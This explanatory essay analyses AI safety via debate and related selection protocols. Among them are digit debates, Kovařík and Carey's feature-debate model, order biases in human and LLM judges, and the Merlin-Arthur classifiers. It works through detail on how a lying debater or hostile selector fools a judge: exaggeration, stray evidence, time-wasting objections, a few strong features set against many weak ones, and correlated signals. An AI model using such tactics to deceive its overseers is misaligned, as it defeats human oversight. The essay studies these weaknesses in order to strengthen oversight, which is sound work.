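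Suppose selectors may show only features that are present. If some possible case with the false answer has all the features of the true case and more, then anything an honest debater can show also fits the false answer, so the debater cannot refute it, however large the budget. This helps lies that exaggerate. For example, a company that can produce only the complaints it has received cannot refute a critic who says there were many more.

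If the rule were reversed so that debaters could reveal only dark segments, a different set of lies would be irrefutable. Any dark segment would refute "8", but the lie "1" would be irrefutable for six true digits, because every segment that is dark in those digits is also dark in a 1. If the true digit were 8, the honest debater would have no segments to reveal.

Although "8" is the hardest lie to refute, 8 is also the only digit that a judge can prove from lit segments, because every other digit's lit segments also fit 8. The proof takes four segments. The judge needs the middle segment to rule out 0, the lower left to rule out 9, and the upper right to rule out 6. A 2 also lights those three, so the judge needs either the upper left or the lower right to rule it out. In a debate with precommitment, one segment is enough for a true 8, because the honest debater only has to rule out the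 digit that the liar has named.

### Irrefutable lies can still be unconvincing

How much an irrefutable lie helps the liar depends on the judge. Suppose the true digit is 5, the liar claims "8", and the judge sees three lit segments.

A judge who checks only for consistency cannot reject either answer, and she would be no wiser if she saw all five lit segments.

A judge who treats the three segments as a random draw does better. There are ten ways to draw three segments from the five in a 5, and 35 ways to draw three from the seven in an 8. The chance of drawing the three she sees is therefore 1/10 if the digit is 5 and 1/35 if it is 8, so she favours 5 by 3.5 to 1. The liar can't change this by choosing different segments, because any three lit segments of a 5 give the same ratio. The odds in favour of 5 also rise with the number of segments shown, from 1.4 to 1 after one segment to 21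 to 1 after all five. She is never shown a dark segment, but each additional lit segment that isn't the upper right or lower left makes an 8 less likely.

A judge who takes into account that the consultant chooses which segments to show has another reason to doubt the liar. If the digit were really an 8, a consultant who could show three segments would choose the middle, the lower left and the upper right, because the only other digit with all three is 2. If he shows her the top, the bottom and the lower right instead, she can infer that he had no better segments to show.

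Telling the judge how many segments are lit would also expose the lie. If she knew that five were lit, she could reject 8 without seeing any of them.

On a perfect display, then, a judge who expects random draws would never choose 8 over 5. The judge in the digit debate also expected random draws, so it could have learned that an 8 has more ink than a 5 and allowed for that. Yet liars still convinced it that some 5s were 8s. Real handwriting must therefore help liars in a way that a perfect display does not.

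### Faulty segments and stray ink

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *LED Display Domain* (1988), a test problem for classification programs taken from the book *Classification and Regression Trees*, uses a faulty seven-segment display. Each segment has a 10 per cent chance of being inverted, so that a lit segment goes dark or a dark one lights up. The University of Toronto's *Led dataset*, another description of the problem, gives the error rate of the best possible classifier as 26 per cent. The complete display therefore sometimes supports a wrong answer, and an honest debater could not correct it even by showing every segment.

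A 5 and an 8 differ only in the upper right and lower left segments. With this much noise, at least one of the two is wrongly lit in 19 per cent of 5s, and a liar arguing for 8 can truthfully reveal that it is lit. Each of these two segments is lit in 90 per cent of 8s but only 10 per cent of 5s. The honest debater has no lit segment that supports 5 as strongly, because each of the other five is lit in 90 per cent of both digits. If each debater reveals one segment, a judge who assumes the segments were drawn at random favours 8 by about 6.6 to 1.

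So the overlap between the digits leaves the honest debater without strong evidence, while the liar's strong evidence comes from the fault.

Handwriting offers many more opportunities for such accidents, because an image has hundreds of pixels and people write sloppily. An example with invented frequencies shows how the liar can win. Suppose each of thirty pixels, perhaps along the two strokes that would close a 5 into an 8, has ink in 60 per cent of 8s but only 10 per cent of 5s. If the pixels were independent, the average 5 would have ink on three of them, and 82 per cent of 5s would have ink on at least two, of which the liar reveals two.

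The honest debater reveals two typical pixels of a 5, each inked in 90 per cent of 5s. An 8 has strokes in much the same places, so these pixels are also inked in 60 per cent of 8s. Suppose an 8 has 180 inked pixels on average and a 5 has 150. Any given inked pixel is then 1.2 times less likely to be drawn at random from an 8 than from a 5, just as each segment of an 8 was less likely to be drawn on the clock display. The judge calculates as follows.

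- Each honest pixel favours 5 by (0.9 / 0.6) × 1.2 = 1.8, and the two together by 3.24.
- Each of the liar's pixels favours 8 by (0.6 / 0.1) / 1.2 = 5, and the two together by 25.
- The four pixels together favour 8 by 25 / 3.24, or about 7.7 to 1.

All four pixels are ink from a real 5, and the correction for the amount of ink is far too small to make 5 the best-supported answer.

The result changes if the liar claims "6", because the honest debater then has strong evidence of his own, while the liar's accidental evidence is as good as before. Suppose that 70 per cent of 5s but only 5 per cent of 6s have ink at certain pixels in the top right corner, and that 5s and 6s have equal amounts of ink overall. Ink at two of those pixels favours 5 by 14 × 14, or 196 to 1. Even if the liar finds two pixels that each favour 6 by 6 to 1, the honest debater still wins by more than 5 to 1.

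Neighbouring pixels in real images are correlated, because a single stray stroke covers several of them. Fewer 5s would therefore have any misleading ink than if pixels were independent, but those that did would have more of it. A judge that multiplied the ratios would also count the same stray stroke more than once. A trained classifier can learn that neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information, but six random pixels seldom include close neighbours, so this judge would have seen few examples in training.

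### Allowing blank pixels

On a perfect clock display, any two digits differ in at least one segment, so letting debaters reveal dark segments removes all 21 irrefutable lies. For example, lit segments alone can't prove that a digit is 5, but two dark segments can. A dark upper right segment refutes "8" and leaves only 5 and 6, and a dark lower left segment then rules out 6. Proving a true 8 still takes four lit segments, because an 8 has no dark segments to reveal.

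The faulty display improves nearly as much. The liar used to have the upper hand in 19 per cent of 5s, and now has it only in the 1 per cent where both of the segments that separate 5 from 8 are wrongly lit. In the other 18 per cent, one of these segments is wrongly lit and the other is dark. The liar reveals the lit segment and the honest debater reveals the dark one, and they cancel out because each favours its side by 9 to 1.

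For handwritten digits, the judge would have to learn from pixels anywhere in the image, blank or inked. A random draw is then equally likely to land on any position, whatever the digit, so no correction for the amount of ink is needed. Each of the liar's two pixels now favours 8 by 6 to 1, and together they favour it by 36 to 1. The outcome depends on what the honest debater can find.

| The honest debater's two pixels | Each favours 5 by | Result |
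|---|---|---|
| inked, where 90% of 5s and 60% of 8s have ink | 1.5 | 8 wins by 16 to 1 |
| blank, where 10% of 5s and 60% of 8s have ink | 2.25 | 8 wins by 7 to 1 |
| blank, where 10% of 5s and 90% of 8s have ink | 9 | 5 wins by 2.25 to 1 |

In the second row, the honest debater points to blanks in the same region where the liar found his stray ink, and still loses. A blank there is weak evidence because 40 per cent of 8s are blank at that pixel too. Ink where ink is rare can be much stronger evidence than a blank where blanks are common. To win, the honest debater needs pixels where more than 85 per cent of 8s have ink. Whether such pixels exist depends on how much people's 8s vary in size, slant and position. A single black pixel in a handwritten digit may prove much less than Irving and colleagues suggest when they write that an honest debater could prove a digit isn't an 8 by showing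 black where the 8 would be white. Their claim is true of a clock display.

The liar can also use blank pixels. A particular 5 may lack ink where most 5s have it, for example because its top bar is short. In the invented frequencies, 90 per cent of 5s and 60 per cent of 8s have ink at one such pixel, so a blank there favours 8 by 4 to 1. The stray ink favours 8 more strongly, so this liar wouldn't use the blank, but a liar with a neater 5 might have to.

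This version would need a new judge, because the original never saw an open black pixel in training, although its first input layer would let it distinguish one from a hidden pixel. The new judge would probably be less accurate on random pixels, since most of a digit image is background.

### Which absences matter

Some research on explaining classifiers suggests which blanks an honest debater should reveal. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the term *pertinent negative* from medicine and criminology for a feature whose absence is necessary to a conclusion. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have either flu or pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Someone who could mention only the symptoms the patient has could not rule out pneumonia.

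Their method looks for the smallest amount of ink that, if added to an image, would change a classifier's answer. An optional term keeps the altered image close to a realistic digit. They applied the method to a network that classified 99.4 per cent of test digits correctly. For one 3, it found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. For a 4, it found the horizontal line that would close the top and make a 9. An honest debater would want to reveal the gap at the top of the 4 when a liar passes it off as a 9, but the rules of the digit debate forbid this.

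The same applies to tables of data. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network to rate a company's invoices as low, medium or high risk from events such as an unusually large payment or a vendor without a street address. They asked experts to assess explanations of its ratings for 45 invoices. In 90.3 per cent of cases the experts accepted the features that the explanation method cited as present, and in 94.7 per cent they accepted those it cited as absent. In one medium-risk invoice, the vendor was registered with the company but sold goods of a type known to be risky. The vendor did not appear on any list of forbidden trading partners, which an auditor could not show by citing only events that had occurred. The expert said that the invoice would certainly have been blocked if the vendor had been on such a list.

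Dhurandhar and colleagues expect missing features to matter most when two classes are similar. To tell a microwave from an aeroplane, the features that are present are probably enough, and a list of everything missing would overwhelm the reader. Precommitment reduces this problem in a debate, because once the liar has said "9", the honest debater only needs to reveal the gap at the top of the 4 rather than list everything a 4 lacks.

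## True answers that take more features to show than false ones

The rules of the digit debate kept the honest debater from showing blank pixels. Even if he could show any feature, he might still lose, because his answer may take more features to establish than the judge has time to see. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that we can learn only from experience whether this is true in a particular setting. Kovařík and Carey built a simple mathematical model, the *feature debate*, in which one can calculate when the true answer wins.

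### The feature debate

A world w in this model is an endless list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The true answer to the question is f(w), for some function f, and is also between 0 and 1. If the question is whether a loan applicant will repay, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Most features may have nothing to do with the question.

Both debaters know the whole world. The judge knows only how common each kind of world is. The game has four steps.

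1. Each debater names an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
2. A coin toss decides who starts. The debaters take turns to reveal one feature each, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge averages f over all the worlds that match the 2N revealed features, giving more weight to common worlds. This average is her final belief, f̂.
4. Debater 1, who answered a₁, scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 scores the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief therefore wins.

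Each debater in this game names whichever answer he expects to score best, and nobody is assigned to defend the truth, so the true answer wins only if it is also the easiest to defend. The judge treats what she sees as a random draw, as the loan officer does with the broker's entries, and ignores that somebody chose it.

### Where the judge's belief ends up

Once the debaters have named different answers, one wants to maximize the judge's belief and the other wants to minimize it. If both play perfectly, her final belief depends only on who goes first.

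low = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of f̂

high = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of f̂

The n in the subscripts is N, and i₁, i₂, and so on are the features in the order they are revealed. In the first line, the debater who wants a high belief starts. He picks the feature that leads to the highest final belief, given that his opponent will answer with the feature that lowers it most, and so on to the last turn. In the second line, the debater who wants a low belief starts. As in the digit debate, moving second is never a disadvantage, so low is never greater than high.

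Because of the coin toss, the judge ends at low half the time and at high half the time. A debater wants his answer to be close to both. For any answer between low and high, the two distances add up to exactly high − low, and for any answer outside that range they add up to more. Kovařík and Carey conclude that the best answers are precisely those between low and high. The winning answer can therefore miss the truth by as much as

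error = the larger of |low − f(w)| and |high − f(w)|

Suppose low is 0.2, high is 0.6 and the true answer is 0.9. Every answer from 0.2 to 0.6 is equally good for the debaters, and the judge may adopt 0.2, which is wrong by 0.7.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the error is zero. Either debater can reveal all of those features alone, and the other can't hide them. So neither can keep the judge's belief away from the truth, and low and high both equal f(w). The same is true in any world where the true answer has a sufficient reason of at most N features, even if f depends on many more features in other worlds.

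This guarantee no longer holds once the answer depends on N + 1 features. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error can then be as large as possible in the worst world, and that for some questions it averages one half over all worlds. Their proofs use two questions, one about a claim with many parts and one about odd and even numbers.

### Ten parts that must all work

Suppose a machine runs only if all ten of its parts work. The judge thinks each part has an even chance of working, independently of the others. In fact all ten work, so the machine runs and the true answer is 1. Before the debate the judge gives this answer a probability of 1 in 1,024, so she is 99.9 per cent sure the machine won't run.

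The honest debater reveals working parts one at a time. Each one doubles the probability that the machine runs, but the probability starts so low that it stays small until near the end.

| Working parts revealed | Judge's probability that the machine runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

The liar has no evidence, because no part is broken. He uses his turns to reveal irrelevant features, such as the colour of the casing. If he had to reveal parts of the machine, he would be helping his opponent, and five features each would be enough to prove the truth. A rule that excluded irrelevant features would therefore help the honest debater a lot in this case, if the judge could tell which ones they were.

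With nine features per debater, one short of the ten needed, the judge ends at 50 per cent. To make the error at this point as large as possible, Kovařík and Carey replace the yes-or-no parts with features that are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and make the answer 1 only if every relevant feature is exactly 1. A single hidden feature then leaves the judge at zero, because the chance that it is exactly 1 is zero. A smooth function produces almost as large an error. If f is the product of the features, each raised to the power 99, one hidden feature leaves the judge at 1 per cent when the true answer is 1.

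The liar benefits only when he denies a claim with many parts. If he says that a machine runs when one part is broken, the honest debater wins with one feature by revealing that part. Similarly, one bug refutes the claim that a program has no bugs, but showing that there are none may require going through the whole program.

A judge whose starting odds are right will seldom meet this problem. All ten parts work in only one machine in 1,024, and in all the others, showing one broken part is enough to give the right answer. Kovařík and Carey judge a debate by its worst world, a strict standard, but they also point out that such failures could become normal if the judge's starting beliefs are wrong. If each part works 99 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of machines run. A judge who still thinks each part has an even chance of working would get most machines wrong whenever the debate is too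 short to show her all ten parts.

### When partial evidence is worthless

Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of ten features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature is again a fair coin flip. A judge who has seen nine of the ten still gives each answer a probability of one half, because the unseen feature determines the answer and is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

With nine features each, the debaters could reveal all ten between them. However, the debater who would lose from full disclosure reveals only irrelevant features, and his opponent can show at most nine of the ten. The judge's estimate therefore stays at one half. This happens in every world, so the average error is one half. This failure is milder than the one with the machine because the judge knows she hasn't learned anything, whereas after seeing five working parts she is 97 per cent sure of the wrong answer.

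The debate becomes unstable if the judge expects 1s to be rare. Suppose she thinks that each of the ten features has a 1 per cent chance of being 1, while in fact all ten are 1s. Before the debate she gives "odd" a probability of 9 per cent, since she expects no 1s and zero is even. The first 1 raises this to 92 per cent, the second lowers it to 7 per cent and the third raises it to 93 per cent, because each time she expects no more 1s. With three features per debater, whoever moves last can reveal either another 1 or something irrelevant, so he can always leave her more than 90 per cent sure of his answer. Such a world would be extremely rare if the judge were right about how often 1s occur, but it could be common if she were wrong.

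### Objections that use up time

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue about where somebody should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the judge stopped listening after the objection, she would choose Alaska.

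Kovařík and Carey add such objections to any question f by multiplying it by a second function, S(x, y), of two further features. S equals 0 if x is exactly 1 and y is not, and otherwise it equals 1. Here x represents a possible problem and y its solution. Both can take any value from 0 to 1, so the judge initially considers a value of exactly 1 practically impossible, and the problem does not affect her belief. If the liar reveals that x is 1, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, because she still expects y to be something other than 1. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal that y is also 1, which only restores the judge's earlier belief.

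Each side uses one feature in this exchange, but the liar didn't need his for anything else. Suppose the honest debater has six features and needs four to prove his case. He can answer two such objections, but a third defeats him. A single objection defeats him if it takes three features to answer, because he then needs seven and has only six. The liar wins by revealing one of his own six features.

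The order of play also matters. If the liar has the last turn, he can save an objection until nobody can reply to it, so the honest debater must answer in advance every objection the liar might still raise. To be safe regardless of the order, the honest debater needs enough turns to make his own case and answer every possible objection.

### Forty weak features against three strong ones

In many disputes, the features are independent once the answer is fixed, so the judge can add up their log-odds as the officer did with the loan file. A feature's *weight* is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is positive if the feature favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no". Because the judge only adds, a feature is worth the same whenever it appears and whatever else she has seen. Each debater should therefore reveal his strongest features. If each can reveal N, the judge's final log-odds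 are

starting log-odds + the N largest weights for "yes" − the N largest weights for "no"

where the weights for "no" count as positive amounts. The result is the same whoever goes first, so low equals high and there is exactly one best answer.

That answer can still be badly wrong. Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Forty features each add 0.2 to the log-odds of "yes" (odds of 1.2 to 1 for "yes"), and three features each subtract 2 (7.4 to 1 for "no"). The complete evidence gives 40 × 0.2 − 3 × 2 = +2, a probability of 88 per cent for "yes". If each debater shows three features, the judge gets 3 × 0.2 − 3 × 2 = −5.4, or about 0.5 per cent.

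| Features per debater | Log-odds of "yes" | Probability of "yes" | Probability if there are no irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −1.8 | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | −5.4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | −4.0 | 2% | 7% |
| 17 | −2.6 | 7% | 55% |
| 30 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 40 | +2.0 | 88% | 88% |

In this example, a short debate is worse than no debate, and showing three features per side does more harm than showing one. The liar can make his full case with three features, but the honest debater needs thirty to match it because each of his features is a tenth as strong as each of the liar's.

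The tie at thirty assumes that the liar can fill his other twenty-seven turns with irrelevant features. If all forty-three features bear on the question, he runs out of ones that help him after three turns and has to reveal evidence against himself, as the last column shows. In that case, the honest side takes the lead at seventeen features each. The loan file shows a milder form of the same pattern, where the honest debater would need to open ten ordinary entries to outweigh the broker's three excellent ones, but only seven if the broker also had to open seven.

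The judge's final log-odds differ from the correct ones by the total weight of the features the honest debater has not shown, minus the total weight of those the liar has not shown. After three features each, the honest debater has 37 × 0.2 = 7.4 left and the liar has nothing. A false answer therefore does best when its evidence is concentrated in a few strong features and the evidence for the truth is spread over many weak ones.

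The judge can sometimes notice this. If the debaters reveal their strongest features first, no feature the honest side still holds can be worth more than the last one it revealed. Kovařík and Carey use this fact to show when a judge can stop early. In a debate with ten features each, the log-odds are −3.6 after two rounds. The honest debater's eight remaining turns are worth at most 0.2 each, or 1.6 in total, which is too little to bring the log-odds back to zero. The judge can stop there if she only wants to know who will win the debate.

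To find the truth, she also has to ask how many relevant features she will never see. With forty-three relevant features and three shown by each side, thirty-seven remain. Together they could add as much as 7.4 in favour of "yes" and bring the log-odds to +2, which is where the full evidence stands in this example. If there were only twenty relevant features, the fourteen hidden ones could bring the log-odds to −2.6 at most, and she could confidently answer "no". The debate may therefore have been too short if there are many small, equally strong features.

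Short debates work much better when the features' importance falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider questions where the second feature can matter at most half as much as the first, the third at most half as much as the second, and so on. In this version each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range of values it could have. They calculate that either debater can limit the judge's error to at most 11 per cent of the full range of possible answers in fifteen turns, and to at most 0.6 per cent in fifty-five, whatever the other debater does. There are infinitely many features, but nearly all of them matter too little to make a true answer take long to show.

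### What a difference between first and last shows

Kovařík and Carey suggest a test for someone who doesn't know the true answer, which is to run the same debate twice with a different debater starting each time. If the judge ends at 0.1 in one order and at 0.9 in the other, at least one of these beliefs is wrong by 0.4 or more, whatever the truth is. More generally, the largest possible error is at least half the difference between high and low. The debater who moves second gains exactly the distance between the two answers, provided both lie between low and high.

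The test catches the unstable debate about odd and even numbers, where the last mover always wins, but it misses most of the failures described above. With five features each, the judge of the ten-part machine ends at 3 per cent in either order, although the correct figure is 100. When the features are fair coin flips, the judge of the odd-or-even question ends at one half in either order. When independent features simply add up, the order never matters, so the test gives no warning when the three strong features beat the forty weak ones. A large difference between the two orders therefore shows that something is wrong, but a small difference is little evidence that the answer is right. In the digit debate with precommitment, for example, the order of play made little difference, yet some lies still won.

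With real judges, a difference may also come from the judge instead of the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Going first can never be an advantage in the feature debate, so these judges must have judged differently from the judge in that model, unless the stories themselves account for the gap. The stories may well account for some of it, because there were only four, the true side always spoke first in two and second in the other two, and accuracy ranged from 29 to 72 per cent depending on the story. Running each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

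Older language models showed the opposite preference, favouring the side that spoke last. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, gave GPT-3.5 a set of online debates in which each side had won equally often from each position. The model picked the side in favour of the motion in 61 per cent of debates when that side spoke last, and in 33 per cent when it didn't. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that when language models discussed a question in sequence without a judge, a strong model had more influence on two weaker ones if it spoke first than if it spoke last, and the group was also more accurate. Since order can favour either the first or the last speaker, anyone who uses the test would first need to know how the judge reacts to order when the evidence on both sides is equally good.

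### If the judge learns from the choice of features

A judge who ignores selection misses a lot in the case of the machine. A debater arguing that the machine won't run would reveal a broken part if there were one. If he talks about the colour of the casing instead, a judge who allows for selection can infer that all ten parts work.

The judge can also set rules that make selection informative. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) describe a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases usually go with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite views each give her four historical examples. One has thirty-two examples to choose from and the other has only eight, but the politician can't tell which economist had more.

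Their solution is to reward something arbitrary. The politician might announce that she will be more impressed by countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit. The full version uses sets of four examples, of which the better-supported economist can put together 35,960 and the other only 70. Before the debate, the politician marks about one set in 220 at random and announces that a marked set beats an unmarked one. The better-supported economist will have about 160 marked sets, while the other will usually have none. If both present a marked set, a table of random winners, also published in advance, decides between them. The better-supported economist can nearly always find a set that beats whatever the other presents. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind picks the right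 side at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

This requires each economist to know which examples the other has. If they don't, the politician can publish a random ranking of all the sets and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked set. The wrong side then wins about once in 500 debates, because it holds 70 of the 36,030 available sets.

Such a rule would correctly favour the forty weak features, since it favours the side with more features to choose from. However, it ignores their strength. Twenty-five weak features would add up to only 5, so the three strong ones, which add up to 6, should outweigh them, but the rule would still favour the twenty-five. It works in the politician's case because each of her examples counts equally.

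### If debaters can make claims about many features at once

Debaters in this model can only reveal single features, so they can't say "the first five parts all work" and leave the opponent to dispute it. Kovařík and Carey consider this an important limitation, and it explains much of the damage in their examples. If debaters could challenge each other, the honest debater would ask the liar to name a part of the machine that doesn't work, and the judge would check that one part and find that it works.

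Irving and colleagues describe a method for long calculations, using the example of counting the prime numbers up to some huge limit. One debater states the total and the count for each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

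In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little the judge needs to read. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of a million yes-or-no features equal 1. One debater writes a list that states, after each feature, whether the count so far is odd or even. If his final answer is false, at least one line doesn't follow from the line before it and the feature it adds. His opponent points to such a line. The judge reads the line's number, which takes 20 binary digits, then the two lines and the feature, for 23 digits in all. If the debaters could only reveal single features, one side would have to reveal all million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge must read at least 20 digits for any question that depends on all million features.

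The honest debater would win the case with forty weak features in the same way. He writes a running total of all forty-three weights, ending at +2, and the liar has to point to a mistake, but there isn't one. If the liar writes a total that ends below zero, the honest debater points to the line where it goes wrong, and the judge checks one feature.

This only works with an opponent who can find the false line. The judge accepts every line that nobody disputes, so a lone consultant could write down any total he liked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power and leave open whether debates between real language models would need so few checks. A debater could also make a convincing argument that is so tangled the judge struggles to evaluate it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls this the obfuscated-arguments problem and mentions prover-estimator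 debate, a newer form that aims to reduce the risk.

### If the features share a source

The sums for the forty weak features and the three strong ones are correct only if all the features are independent. Suppose the three strong features against "yes" all come from the same mistaken report, so that together they provide only as much evidence as one of them. The complete evidence then adds up to 8 − 2 = +6, which gives "yes" a probability of 99.8 per cent. After seeing three features from each side, a judge who knew about the report would put "yes" at 20 per cent. A judge who assumed independence would count the report three times and put "yes" at 0.5 per cent, as before.

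*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes a result by Levy and colleagues about a receiver who treats related signals as if they were independent. A sender can lead her to practically any belief by sending her many signals that are related in the right way. This sender designs his own signals, so he will usually have more freedom than a debater, who can only choose among features that already exist.

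The honest debater's forty features may also have a common source. If they all repeat a single weak observation, they are worth 0.2 together instead of 8, and the complete evidence gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 per cent. A judge who sees three features from each side is then very nearly right. If she sees forty from each side and adds them up, she gives "yes", the wrong answer, a probability of 88 per cent.

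## Features that occur under both the true and the false answer

A dishonest selector who argues that a negative review is positive can use only the favorable words that the reviewer wrote. To pass for an honest selector, he needs features that also occur when the answer he argues for is false, and how often they occur in those cases limits how often he can succeed. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proved a simple form of this limit for words in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*.

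### Two selectors and a judge who learns from both

A rationale is a short extract from a text, offered as the ground for classifying it. Chang and colleagues wanted a program that could produce one for either answer, such as the best case for "positive" and the best case for "negative" from the same review. For each answer they train three neural networks. In the game for "positive", the players are

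- an honest selector, who picks a few words from each positive review;
- a liar, who picks a few words from each negative review to make it pass for positive;
- a judge, who sees only the picked words and estimates the probability that they came from a positive review.

Training rewards the judge for telling the two selectors apart and rewards each selector for convincing the judge. Because the judge trains on what each selector chooses, it accounts for the fact that the evidence was selected, as the third loan officer did.

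### A word in 40 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones

Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common, and that "excellent" occurs in 40 per cent of positive reviews and 10 per cent of negative ones. Let p be the share of positive reviews in which the honest selector shows the word, and q the share of negative reviews in which the liar shows it. Neither can show a word that the review doesn't contain, so p is at most 0.4 and q is at most 0.1.

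A judge who knows both rates gives "positive" a probability of p/(p + q) when she sees the word and (1 − p)/((1 − p) + (1 − q)) when she doesn't. Over many negative reviews, the average probability she gives the liar's answer is

q × p/(p + q) + (1 − q) × (1 − p)/((1 − p) + (1 − q))

This average is highest when q equals p, because the word then tells her nothing and she stays at one half. A liar who shows the word less often than the honest selector gives himself away by its absence, and one who shows it more often turns it into a mark of lying. If too few negative reviews contain the word for him to reach p, he does best to show it every time he can. So

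liar's best rate = the smaller of p and the word's frequency in negative reviews

| Honest selector shows the word in | Liar's best rate | Odds for "positive" when the judge sees it | Judge's average belief in "positive", honest selector | Same, liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of positive reviews | 5% | even | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | even | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 10% | 2.5 to 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 56% | 44% |

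The honest selector should therefore show "excellent" whenever he can. If he shows it in only a tenth of positive reviews, the liar can show it equally often in negative ones, and the word becomes worthless as evidence. A word that is at least as common in negative reviews is worthless however often he shows it. Chang and colleagues also prove, under further assumptions, that an honest selector whose rationales have a limited average length should show each word either every time it occurs or never, with at most one exception.

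In the proof, words occur independently and each selector decides on each word without looking at the others. A selector who reads the whole review can instead choose among all its words, like the broker with thirty entries to choose from. Suppose twenty words each have the frequencies of "excellent", and a selector shows any three that the review contains. An honest selector can find three in 99.6 per cent of positive reviews, and a liar can find three in 32 per cent of negative ones. Showing three words therefore favours "positive" by only 3.1 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 if the three words were fixed in advance.

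### Beer and hotel reviews

Chang and colleagues tested the game on Amazon reviews of books and electronics, and on beer and hotel reviews. The selectors could show about 20 per cent of an Amazon review and 10 per cent of the others, preferably in unbroken phrases. Because the honest and lying selectors end up choosing the same words, the tests used one selector for each answer, without giving it the true label.

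Some Amazon reviewers list pros and cons separately, which makes it possible to check whether a selector takes words from the right list. For electronics, 70 per cent of the words chosen for the true answer came from the matching list, as did 76 per cent of those chosen for the false answer. For books, the figures were 69 and 72 per cent. Most of the evidence for the false answer therefore came from points the reviewer had actually made against the true one.

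Paid readers then judged the beer and hotel rationales, with the rest of each review blacked out. They guessed whether the reviewer's verdict was positive or negative, and which aspect of the beer or hotel it concerned. The instructions warned them that the visible words might be misleading, since "This is not bad" could appear with the "not" blacked out.

| Aspect | Case for the true answer: reader gets the verdict right | Case for the false answer: reader accepts the wrong verdict | Reader accepts the wrong verdict and names the intended aspect |
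|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 85% | 68% | 41% |
| Beer, aroma | 81% | 59% | 13% |
| Beer, palate | 85% | 69% | 43% |
| Hotel, location | 83% | 53% | 41% |
| Hotel, service | 93% | 56% | 36% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96% | 62% | 8% |

On average, readers got the verdict right 87 per cent of the time from the honest case and accepted the false verdict 61 per cent of the time. Guessing would have produced 50 per cent. With at most about 100 reviews per aspect, the results for location and service are too close to 50 per cent to count as successful deception.

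The last column is the most useful for predicting which lies work. Random guessing would get both parts right 17 per cent of the time, but for lies about cleanliness readers did so only 8 per cent of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest that reviewers comment on cleanliness briefly and without mixed feelings, so a dirty hotel's review contains hardly any praise of its cleanliness. The selector took praise from other parts of the review instead, and readers noticed that it was about something else. The same happened with a beer whose appearance the reviewer liked, where the evidence selected against its appearance was "really light body like water", a complaint about how the beer felt in the mouth.

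The phrase "not bad" also shows a weakness in the theorem. The word "bad" may occur in many favourable reviews, and a liar can show it to the judge without the "not" beside it. A judge who saw only whole sentences would be harder to fool, because few favourable reviews contain a whole sentence of condemnation.

### A judge who may answer "don't know"

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object that real features are seldom independent, that selectors ought to see the whole case when they choose, and that real players are never perfect. They wanted a quantitative guarantee that holds despite all three problems. The names in their setting come from a protocol in interactive proof theory. Merlin is a helpful selector who argues for the true answer, and Morgana is a hostile selector who argues for a false one. Arthur, the judge,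 sees features from one of them without knowing which, and he may answer "don't know".

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives an example that shows why both selectors are necessary. Suppose the judge has to say whether a photograph contains a ship, and he accepts water as evidence that it does. The helpful selector nearly always succeeds, because most ships are on water. But the hostile selector can also succeed with any photograph of an empty sea, by showing him the water. If the judge accepts only pieces of the ship itself, the helpful selector still succeeds, and the hostile one fails because a photograph without a ship contains no such pieces.

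Three quantities describe how well such an arrangement works when there are two possible answers.

- *Completeness* is how often the judge gives the right answer from the helpful selector's features. "Don't know" counts as a failure.
- *Soundness* is how often the judge avoids the wrong answer when the hostile selector chooses. "Don't know" counts as a success.
- *Precision* concerns the features themselves. Take the features that the helpful selector shows for one case, find all the cases that contain them, and count the share that have the same answer. Average precision is the mean of this share over all cases.

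For the first two, the figure for the worse of the two classes is what matters. If the classes are equally common, a precision of one half means the features provide no information about the answer.

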